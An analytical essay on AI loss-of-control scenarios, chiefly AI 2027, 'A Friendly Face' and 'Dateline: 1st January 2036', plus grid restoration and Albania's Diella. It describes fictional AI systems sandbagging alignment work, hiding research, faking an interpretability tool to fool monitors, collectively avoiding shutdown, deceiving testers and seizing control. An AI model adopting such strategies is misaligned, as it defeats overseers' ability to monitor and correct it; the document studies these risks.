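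Most large power stations need electricity from outside to start up. After a total blackout, operators begin with the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric plants, and use them to start others. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too much demand at once would bring the grid down again. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators restored most of the supply by the next morning, with help from connections to France and Morocco. Restoration would take longer if neighbouring grids were also down or operators couldn't trust the control software.

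Restarting the grid after a total blackout would also let people decide which stations and lines to reconnect, and they could leave out any equipment that the AI system controls. The blackout would cut off the system's own data centres too, which could run on backup power only until the fuel ran out. Rolling blackouts, like those in Scenario 1, avoid both problems for the AI system because the grid never goes down completely. People would then have to black out the grid themselves to be able to restart it without the system's equipment.

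A government would be reluctant to do that, and some patients and vulnerable people would probably die. But a few days without power could do less harm than months of worsening shortages. This option would fail only if operators could not restart the grid without the AI system. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists restoration among the tasks that researchers want AI agents to support. Utilities that adopt such agents could preserve this option by regularly practising a restart without them.

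## AI 2027: an AI that builds its successor and is given authority

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, unlike in the two RAND stories, AI systems build their own successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario in April 2025. Each AI model helps build the next, until one designs a successor to serve its own goals. The company and the government then give that successor more and more to do.

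Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Lifland is a forecaster, and Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working out even if it is unlikely. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, a "race" and a "slowdown". The team wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible.

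### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, tries to catch up. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, because each improvement then speeds up the next.

| Model | In use from | Main work | Speed of algorithmic progress | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Helps researchers write code | 1.5 times normal | Flatters people and sometimes hides failures |
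| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Runs experiments and produces training data | 3 times | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Does all the coding, later supervises Agent-4 | 4 times, then 10 | Misaligned, but not working against OpenBrain |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Does the research and runs cybersecurity | 50 times | Works against OpenBrain |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Research, then business, politics and defence | Not given | Serves Agent-4 |

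Algorithmic progress here means better training methods rather than more computing power. OpenBrain makes this progress at 50 times the normal speed, or about a year's worth every week, and its human researchers can barely follow it.

OpenBrain writes a document called the Spec, which lists the goals and rules its models should follow, and trains each model on it. At first this works fairly well. But most of the later training rewards success at long, difficult tasks, and only a small part rewards honesty. The training process can check honesty only where it can establish the right answer, so elsewhere a claim that merely looks honest scores as well as an honest one.

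The AI Futures Project describes several ways in which such training could weaken the model's adherence to the Spec. The model's concept of honesty might shift until a convenient half-truth no longer counts as a lie. The model might also treat honesty as something it can trade for success at a task. Or an instrumental goal might become a final one. For example, a model might first acquire computing power because an assigned task needs it. Working out that connection every time takes effort, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and the model keeps acquiring computing power without it.

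By September 2027, Agent-4's goals are roughly to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Only the collective of copies has this last goal, much as a company protects itself while its employees come and go. Single copies don't resist shutdown, because OpenBrain starts and stops them all the time and resistance would get in the way of the work. Step 5 of the 2035 story could therefore happen even if every test of a single copy found no self-preservation.

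Many AI models reason by writing out their steps in words, but in AI 2027, OpenBrain's models from Agent-3 onwards pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next. A unit of text carries about 17 bits of information, and the lists can carry more than a thousand times as much. People can't interpret them, and Agent-3, which supervises Agent-4, can't interpret Agent-4's. The AI Futures Project concedes that if models kept reasoning in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic.

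### The evidence and the vote

OpenBrain gets some warning. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies become better at certain alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing those tasks badly on purpose, and the noise may have disrupted the sabotage. Probes, detectors trained to recognise patterns of activity inside a model, also indicate that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while working on something unrelated. When the safety team trains other models to deceive, its methods do not reliably detect or remove the deception.

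This evidence does not prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes are prone to false alarms, and the deliberately deceptive models show only that OpenBrain would probably miss a misaligned model if it had one. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent system. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and after a public outcry the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

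The committee hears that Agent-4 may be working against them and that the whole company depends on it. It also hears that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't solve the problem.

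The vote is believable because a pause has an obvious downside, and its benefit depends on a danger that nobody can demonstrate. The AI Futures Project also thinks it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming, so the committee in AI 2027 may have more evidence than a real one would.

### How Agent-4 designs Agent-5

OpenBrain assigns Agent-4 mainly to research towards its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 wants Agent-5 to share its own goals rather than those in the Spec, so it faces a version of the problem OpenBrain failed to solve. Its drives conflict, and it can't easily tell which are its real goals. It puts off most of these questions and builds Agent-5 around a single aim, making the world safe for Agent-4.

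Agent-4 does much of this work openly, because research on aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks very similar to research on aligning Agent-5 to the Spec. When people ask about the rest, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for them to understand.

This is goal preservation, with the goals passing from one system to another. The misalignment in AI 2027 starts in the older system, Agent-4, whereas the older system in the 2035 story does nothing wrong and the misalignment first appears in its successor. OpenBrain could still prevent Agent-5 by acting on its suspicions about Agent-4.

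The plot depends on alignment being too hard for OpenBrain's researchers but easy enough for Agent-4 to solve in about two months. The AI Futures Project justifies this partly by the amount of labour. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, so each does ten years of thinking in two months. More thinking helps less when researchers are waiting for experiments to run, and OpenBrain is short of computing power for experiments. Agent-4 therefore concentrates on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what the parts inside a neural network do, which takes a lot of thought and relatively little computing. It can also consider designs that contain copies of itself, which would be much less practical for people.

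These are reasonable grounds for thinking Agent-4 has an advantage, but they don't show that it would succeed. If it expected to fail, it might not want a successor, and the AI Futures Project notes that it might try to escape from its data centre instead.

### How Agent-5 gains authority

Agent-5 has learned from the company's internal messages what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee, and it makes sure that none appears. It also builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. OpenBrain still uses the older models as monitors, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are not capable enough to catch Agent-5, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system itself.

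Most of the persuasion is otherwise ordinary. Agent-5 gives good advice, does useful work and lobbies well. The AI Futures Project deliberately avoids giving it the power to talk anyone into anything, and argues that the plot would still work if its political skills were those of a typical corporate lobbyist. People grant it authority in roughly this order:

1. In November 2027, OpenBrain gives it more autonomy to run power plants and data centres, develop products and lobby the government. With the military, it also works on defence research and cyberattacks against China.
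2. In December, senior politicians, officials and military leaders get direct access to it. Formally it only advises them, but many of them talk to it for hours every day.
3. By mid-2028, it controls all of OpenBrain's computing power and has almost complete autonomy. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, which people nearly always give.
4. Later in 2028, OpenBrain releases it to the public, and copies in government manage the economic changes as people lose their jobs.
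5. The armed forces then deploy it widely and agree to take humans out of the loop. In special economic zones, where the government waives most regulations, it plans the construction of factories and directs the workers.

In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, even though Agent-5 receives most of its formal authority later. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup that month, but it decides to become more entrenched first because people could probably still shut it down.

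AI 2027 doesn't clearly explain why a shutdown would fail in early 2028, when human soldiers still outnumber the robots. The most likely reason is that nobody with the power to order a shutdown would want one. The officials rely on Agent-5, and those who distrust it sound like conspiracy theorists. Step 3, dependence, therefore matters more here than the grants of authority that follow it. Agent-5 defeats its safeguards while they still appear to be working, without an open confrontation like the cabinet's failed shutdown order in the 2035 story.

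Rivalry with China contributes to almost every decision to continue AI development. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, which convinces the White House that it is in an arms race. In October, the main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. In November, China offers major concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop while they are winning. In 2028, Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States.

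### Consensus-1 and the ending in 2030

The Chinese model DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

By 2029 both countries have huge arsenals of drones and missiles. Their AI systems propose a peace deal in which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace both systems. Consensus-1 combines the goals of the two misaligned systems that designed it, although its official purpose is to serve the people of both countries.

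With a joint successor, Consensus-1, neither side has to trust the other's promises. Both sides help design it and monitor its installation. Once it runs on most of the important computers on each side, it can enforce the treaty from within, for example by finding data centres that either country has hidden. The arrangement would also be useful between honest parties. It does not work for the humans, because they rely on the AI systems to tell them what Consensus-1 will do.

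Consensus-1 behaves well for several months while its robot factories spread. In early 2030 it gets permission to build in areas where people live. By the middle of the year it finds people too much of an obstacle. It releases biological weapons in major cities, then triggers them, killing almost everyone within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee has the same evidence, but two members vote the other way and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down.

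OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message one another in English. Outside experts join the safety team and question isolated copies about Agent-4's earlier research. The copies can no longer agree on a story, so they contradict one another. The team learns that Agent-4 had mostly solved mechanistic interpretability and was hiding its results so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

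Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in readable English, so people can see what it is planning. It speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then. The team develops Safer-2, which is aligned, by reading Safer-1's reasoning and trying different training methods. Safer-2 helps to build Safer-3, which designs the superintelligent Safer-4.

People give Safer-4 much of the same authority that Agent-5 receives in the race ending. It advises the President, steers negotiations with China and helps to run the economy and the government, and the US builds a robot army. It also designs a Consensus-1 with DeepCent-2. The endings differ mainly in whether the AI system with this authority is aligned, so in AI 2027 step 2 is dangerous only when combined with step 5.

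The good ending also depends heavily on luck. The AI systems write most of the tests and safety arguments for Safer-4, and the human researchers know that they couldn't detect a mistake until it was too late. The AI Futures Project says that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and is not a recommendation. The Oversight Committee could also use its control of Safer-4 to end democracy. China does worse, since its own AI system secretly betrays it and later helps overthrow its government.

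*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a follow-up written for the AI Futures Project, questions how easily OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. In this version, two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, so the pressure to continue no longer comes only from China.

### What the scenario argues and what it stipulates

The best-supported claim in the story is that training could produce a model with the wrong goals. The general mechanism is simple, and the AI Futures Project cites evidence from real models, including an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system for higher scores. Agent-4's particular goals are much less certain. The team chose them to make the story concrete and thinks it quite plausible that such a system would care about people to some extent.

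In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 also wants to do research and acquire resources forever, but it willingly leaves Earth to Safer-4 in return for a share of space. Humanity survives because one powerful AI system wants it to. Extinction in the race ending requires that neither Agent-5 nor DeepCent-2 cares enough about people to leave them a single planet. Humans could lose control of the AI systems even if one of them did care that much, so a reader could reject the extinction by biological weapons and still accept most of the earlier plot.

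The plot's speed is based on the team's estimates for *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to far exceeding people at everything. For each stage, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help and how much AI would speed up the work. A stage that would take people four years, for instance, takes about a month at 50 times the speed. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December.

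The calculation allows for bottlenecks. Agent-3 supplies the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster. Overall progress speeds up even less, because about half of it comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. The final figures are still judgements about systems that don't exist. The AI Futures Project thought the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, they would take five years, and the Oversight Committee would have much longer to investigate Agent-4.

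AI 2027 also assumes many human decisions, including the committee's vote and the rejection of China's offer. These could easily go differently, as the slowdown ending shows.

### Criticism of the timelines and the authors' revisions

The title has misled some readers about when the team expected AGI. In April 2025, the team considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. They added a clarifying note at the top of the scenario in November 2025.

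AI 2027's original timelines model relied largely on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. According to the evaluation organisation METR, this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. A forecaster has to decide whether the doublings will keep getting faster. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the model predicts that AI will complete tasks of unlimited length by then. If every doubling takes four months, only ten fit into 40 months, and the length grows about a thousandfold.

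Such a small difference in the assumed trend can change the forecast completely. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list this as a serious weakness of the method. They add that nobody knows what length of task an AI must handle before it can replace human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

Forecasters at FutureSearch (2026) studied and adapted the team's models around the time of publication. They expected superhuman coders to arrive later than the team did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that the scenario had seemed far-fetched but many of its specific predictions now looked close to reality.

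The team has accepted some of the criticism. A July 2025 update to the model moved its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, and in December the team corrected an error in a published graph. The original model's median was December 2028, but Lifland had set his own at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 was closer. On government intervention, Lifland and colleagues decided in August 2026 to forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but a government that expects to intervene can't read them as predictions of what will happen.

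The forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

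By August, Lifland and colleagues had two more ways of estimating this date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The extra speed would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, putting the date in the spring of 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, and the team moved its forecasts slightly earlier. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased. The AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by late November 2026.

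The team has also graded the scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months.

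The scenario also predicted how much AI would speed up AI software research overall. This speedup is smaller than coding uplift because research also needs computing power for experiments. It was behind the predicted pace, mainly because the team's starting figure was too high. A METR trial published after the scenario found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. The AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that it had not known about the trial, and that uplift had still grown significantly during the year.

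By August 2026, the team's estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland and colleagues also recorded some clear misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, but as far as they could tell, this had not happened. Their chosen measure of public concern about AI also showed no increase.

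These grades support the scenario's account of how quickly AI improves, which is step 1 of the 2035 story. They provide very little evidence about the later steps. The graded predictions cover measures such as revenue, test scores and computing power, while Agent-4's scheming and the handover to Agent-5 are set in late 2027. Even if AI improves at exactly the predicted pace, Agent-4 could turn out to be aligned, or the committee could vote to stop.

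### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues for working out such a plan in detail, because governments can't regulate or react sensibly without knowing what outcome they want.

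Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal. The two countries regulate advanced AI together, so each can take time to check that its systems are safe without fearing that the other will race ahead. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes as it does because of that fear, and the generals later agree to take humans out of the loop for the same reason. Under a verified agreement, a committee that had doubts about a model could stop using it without giving up the country's lead.

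Plan A also changes who holds authority. As OpenBrain rises, authority becomes concentrated in one company and one committee, and then in one AI system. Plan A would spread power across more companies and countries and require more transparency from AI laboratories, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Neither measure alone would stop people from becoming dependent on an AI system, and the country in the 2035 story loses the ability to take its tasks back at step 3 through such dependence.

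Spreading power among several AI systems protects people less if the systems cooperate. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 belong to rival countries and have different goals, but they still work together against the humans. Several systems would check one another only if at least some of them were aligned, or if people could detect a secret agreement between them.

The review *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026) largely endorses the advice but places the narrative halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. It predicts that the real future will be harder for people to understand. The plan also requires the US and Chinese governments to agree, but in the race ending of *AI 2027*, China is desperate for a pause and the United States refuses.

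If Plan A worked, there would be no superintelligence in 2035. But a government could still put a less capable system in charge of its ministries and its grid, and the AI systems in the RAND stories cause trouble without being superintelligent. So the delay would help with the 2035 scenario only if governments also used the time to decide which powers they should not hand over.

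## Two stories about safeguards that fail: "A Friendly Face" and "Dateline: 1st January 2036"

Two stories, both much shorter than *AI 2027*, describe different ways that safeguards could stop protecting people, as they do in step 6 of the 2035 story. In "A Friendly Face", a company tests an AI assistant thoroughly and releases it over its safety team's objections. In "Dateline: 1st January 2036", governments promise safeguards but don't enforce them, and humanity dies out at about the time the 2035 story ends.

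### An assistant that passes every test

Von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues wrote *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (2023) as an example of how people could lose control of AI, not as a prediction. They developed it at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers try out AI safety research. The story begins in 2026, when the company MegaAI has trained a language model that exceeds expert level on most intelligence benchmarks. MegaAI turns the model into Friendlyface, a personal assistant meant to make everyone's life better and easier. Friendlyface can send messages and book flights, but only after the user confirms each action. It can write almost any program but may not run one on its own initiative.

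During training, three other AI systems judge each of Friendlyface's decisions. One predicts whether a court would find it lawful, another whether a good doctor would find it healthy for the user, and the third whether the user will later be glad of it. All three judge only what Friendlyface does, so a system that behaved well for the wrong reasons would score just as highly.

The safety team tries to provoke harmful or illegal behaviour and finds none, but still declares the system unsafe. The team worries about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with an unintended goal behaves as its developers want until it no longer needs to. Friendlyface can tell that it is being tested before release, as real models now often can, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If it had a hidden goal, it would have a reason to behave well during the tests, because MegaAI would otherwise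 retrain it or cancel the release.

How much a passed test proves depends on how often a deceptive system would fail it. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that Friendlyface is deceptive, and that an honest system would always pass. If a deceptive system would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If a deceptive system would recognise the test and always pass, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the team runs. Examining the model's internals might show whether it is deceptive, but the team's tools can't interpret its more abstract concepts.

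The managers fear losing customers to a rival and to a free assistant, so they give the team only four more weeks. The managers will cancel the launch if the team proves that Friendlyface is deceptively aligned. Otherwise, they will release it to a limited group of users. This rule practically decides the outcome because, as the team has just explained, no available method can settle the question, so whichever side has to provide proof will lose. The managers never seriously consider requiring proof of safety instead, which could have kept Friendlyface in the laboratory indefinitely.

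### From release to control

The head of the safety team resigns and warns the press. A lawsuit to stop the launch fails because MegaAI has complied with every consumer protection law. Users love Friendlyface, and one says it saved her marriage. Then rival companies lose data and key staff, and one accuses Friendlyface of hacking it, but nobody can prove anything. The safety team's new head asks to meet the board. Only two executives come, and the company fires him the next day for allegedly colluding with competitors.

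Later, the managers meet in the mountains without electronic devices. The finance chief admits that Friendlyface writes her emails and that she just reads them and says "send", sometimes without knowing the recipient. The confirmation step still works, but she has stopped using it to make decisions. The chief executive replies that revenues are soaring. Chin and colleagues define control to include setting goals as well as achieving them, so by their definition the managers are losing control even while the company makes the profits they want.

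A year after the launch, the board members are figureheads. Friendlyface controls people's access to their devices and bank accounts, and it has some opponents jailed or killed in staged accidents. Von Wendt and colleagues never reveal Friendlyface's real goal, which it acquired in training and keeps hidden. The only clue is that MegaAI has far more computing power than its services need, and the extra power would help with almost any goal.

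People could have stopped Friendlyface at several points. MegaAI could have refused to release it, or withdrawn it during the limited release, when few people relied on it. After the incidents at rival companies, a regulator with the power to inspect MegaAI's systems might have found evidence that the rivals couldn't find. The meeting in the mountains is probably the last good opportunity. The managers have begun to suspect the problem, Friendlyface can't overhear them, and they still formally run the data centres. But they don't try to shut it down, which would cost the company most of its revenue.

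The weakest part of the plot is how Friendlyface gets from drafting emails to controlling bank accounts. Its users carelessly approve what it drafts, which explains the emails. To control the accounts, it would have to get access from the banks or break in, and the story shows neither. One commenter on *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* found a takeover by persuasion plausible, but thought the plot neglected hacking and the use of AI to speed up AI research. In the current version of the story, the managers do mention that earlier versions of Friendlyface developed parts of the present one, so step 4 of the 2035 scenario happens in the background.

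Other readers asked why humans would die out, as the ending implies. One of the writers replied that a superintelligent AI would probably turn the Earth into computing hardware, since greater intelligence helps with any goal, but that the team had not discussed this enough to include it. A reader objected that the Earth holds only a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources and is a hot place to run a computer compared with Pluto. The story does not settle the question, but people have already lost control by the end, whether or not they die out.

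### Warnings that lead to no general change

The futurist David Wood published "Dateline: 1st January 2036" in June 2024. Its narrator is an isolated AI system that has outlived humanity. Wood calls the story a "self-unfulfilling scenario" because he hopes it will help people avoid that outcome.

Wood's warnings follow a pattern in which a technology fails or someone misuses it, people find excuses, and nobody changes how the world governs technology. The first warnings are real, such as WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted up to 300,000 computers in 2017. The later ones are fictional and much worse. In 2028, a group that hates technology uses a hacked AI model to design a virus, which kills nearly a billion people. The next year, a sect that worships an AI deity almost starts a nuclear war. An AI system in another country prevents the war, but most people dismiss the report because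 they distrust that country's hackers.

Wood's best-documented example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when its data indicated that a stall was near. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Wood blames commercial pressure, inadequate pilot training and a lenient regulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) supports much of this account. The committee's investigators found that Boeing let MCAS act on data from a single sensor and concealed the software's existence from pilots. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, whereas federal guidelines assume a response within four.

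Wood writes that the pilots could not regain control from MCAS, but one crew did. The day before the first crash, a faulty sensor triggered the software on the same aircraft during a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut the power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. That crew had the same switches but didn't know that using them had solved the problem the day before.

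Aviation authorities did eventually act on the warning. They let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, but grounded it within days of the second. It was still grounded 18 months later, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. Wood complains that people failed to apply the lesson to the software that controls other infrastructure, which is harder to check than aircraft software. The example suggests that an industry with a strong regulator and thorough accident investigations can correct itself, though in this case only after hundreds of deaths. A country that had handed its government and grid to one AI system might not be able to correct its mistake after a first failure.

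### Three pledges without enforcement

In Wood's story, a coalition of AI safety advocates persuades governments and companies to sign three pledges:

1. AI should never have sole control of dangerous weapons.
2. An independent licensing body should audit advanced AI systems before their release.
3. Work should continue on tamper-proof ways to shut down advanced AI systems remotely.

The third pledge is weaker than it sounds, because signatories could keep it without installing an off switch. Many politicians sign with little interest in the subject. When someone breaks a pledge, governments cover up the breach unless they have a political reason to object. Wood mentions no inspectors or penalties.

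The coalition is already weak by then. A United Nations assembly in 2025 concentrates on present harms such as bias and job losses. People who want superintelligence as soon as possible encourage this focus because it draws attention away from more advanced systems. Governments also fail to implement a second version of the EU AI Act. Wood invented this second version, but the real Act does require human oversight of some systems.

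The developers moving fastest never join the coalition. They work in secret, mislead outsiders about what they are building, and have far more money. One of them wins the race to superintelligent AI, and it would have avoided an audit even if every signatory had kept its promises. To stop it, governments would have needed a way to find secret projects, such as tracking AI chip sales, and legal power over companies that had not signed.

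### How humanity ends

The narrator of "Dateline" reconstructs the ending from incomplete records. After the near-war of 2029, the climate suddenly shifts, farming collapses in many regions, and billions of people become refugees. Some countries use AI to try to repair the climate, which helps certain regions but brings droughts and floods to others. When those countries refuse to stop, attackers adapt the 2028 virus to kill their leaders. Others respond with malicious software aimed at enemy infrastructure. The software overwhelms communications, and nuclear weapons launch unexpectedly because they depend on faulty AI systems in ways nobody had fully understood. In this ending, no AI system seizes power or resists a shutdown order.

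Keeping the pledges might not have prevented this. The weapons could have had human commanders as well as AI connections, so the launches might not have broken the ban on sole AI control. A thorough audit might have found the connections, but a remote off switch might have been useless once communications failed.

The plot needs several disasters in quick succession, which makes it look unlikely. Wood defends this by arguing that the biggest surprises come from "near simultaneous combinations of events". His defence is reasonable because most of his disasters cause the next one. If the climate shift, the failed repair, the virus, the malicious software and the launches were independent and each had a one-in-five chance, all five would happen about once in 3,000 cases. If the climate shift had a one-in-five chance and each later disaster had an even chance of following the one before, all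 five would happen once in 80 cases. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why treating the disasters as independent would understate the plot's likelihood.

A long chain of events also gives people many ways to prevent the ending, and some of them, such as limiting climate change, have little to do with governing AI. The superintelligent AI that wins the race has no clear role in the final disaster, so the ending does little to support Wood's warnings about superintelligence. The last step in the chain is the weakest, because Wood moves almost immediately from the accidental launches to human extinction without explaining why nobody survives.

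### Defeated and missing safeguards

An existing safeguard is *defeated* when the AI system makes it ineffective, as Friendlyface does by behaving well during tests. A safeguard is *missing* when institutions never put it in place, or promised it and did not follow through, as with the audits and off switches in "Dateline".

Accident investigators make a similar distinction. *The Tripod Beta user guide*, from the Energy Institute, tells them to ask which barriers should have prevented an accident, and whether each one failed, was effective or was missing. A barrier can also fail without anything defeating it. The switches in the 737 MAX worked, but the crew did not know when to use them. MegaAI's confirmation step worked too, but the finance chief approved whatever Friendlyface wrote.

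The 2035 story contains both defeated and missing safeguards:

| Safeguard | What happens in the 2035 story | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's access | The system cancels it | Defeated |
| Approval steps | The system removes them | Defeated |
| Independent tests of the successor | The old system writes most of the tests | Largely missing |
| A separate way to shut the system down | Every order travels through equipment the system runs | Missing |
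| Staff who can run the grid | They retire, and nobody trains replacements | Missing by 2035 |

The phrase "overrides its safeguards" describes only the first two of the five rows. It suggests that the AI system caused the ending, although people had left out the measures that could have limited the damage. With a separate off switch and enough trained engineers, ministers might have recovered even after the system removed its approval steps.

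In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a method from safety engineering and point out that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still cause harm if it lacks proper controls. MCAS, though not a modern AI system, also followed its design while acting on false data.

The distinction resembles the one between active and passive loss of control but doesn't match it exactly. In one form of passive loss described in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), people stop overseeing a system because they trust it and nobody requires them to continue. The missing safeguard in that case is a rule requiring oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also lists competitive pressure as a reason for delegating decisions, and MegaAI's managers are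 under a lot of it. But missing safeguards matter in active loss of control too. In the 2035 story, for example, nobody built a separate off switch.

Governments can supply many missing safeguards with laws, money and enforcement, but preventing a capable system from defeating safeguards may require methods that nobody has yet. If Wood's licensing body had existed and audited Friendlyface, it would probably have approved the release, unless it had better tests than MegaAI or refused to license any system whose goals it could not verify.

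## What authority AI systems hold today in governments and power grids

The 2035 story depends on people handing authority to an AI system (step 2), coming to rely on it (step 3) and then finding they can't take the authority back (step 7). Governments and grid operators already use AI, so their experience gives some evidence on all three steps. As of late 2026, the systems they have described publicly mostly give advice, and people make the decisions. Power grids contain much equipment that acts without human approval, but most of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote.

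### Diella, Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reported that Diella was to oversee all public procurement contracts, through which the government buys goods, services and building work. The article also reported Rama's promise that tenders, in which companies compete for these contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption". A corrupt official can rig a tender by, for example, writing requirements that only a friend's company meets. Rama argued that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation.

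Legally, Diella is not a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, and that the cabinet of 16 the President approved did not include Diella. Article 2 of a presidential decree instead made Prime Minister Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". In a statement covered by Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the President's office said this article gave the prime minister a specific function. Diella therefore has no vote in cabinet and no signature, and Rama answers for what it does, so under a strict definition it had received no delegated authority.

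A month after the announcement, DW found that Diella still gave the portal's users simple answers, and found no evidence that it made decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". The government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervisors.

In 2026 Rama presented a new electronic procurement system with a larger role for Diella. Companies would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding, because Diella would draw the information from more than 40 public registers. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. But the government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that humans will still make the decisions, and work on the system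 was only about to begin at that point. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, while ABC News Albania's *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* says it will start this autumn. Either way, Diella spent its first year as minister without doing the job Rama had announced.

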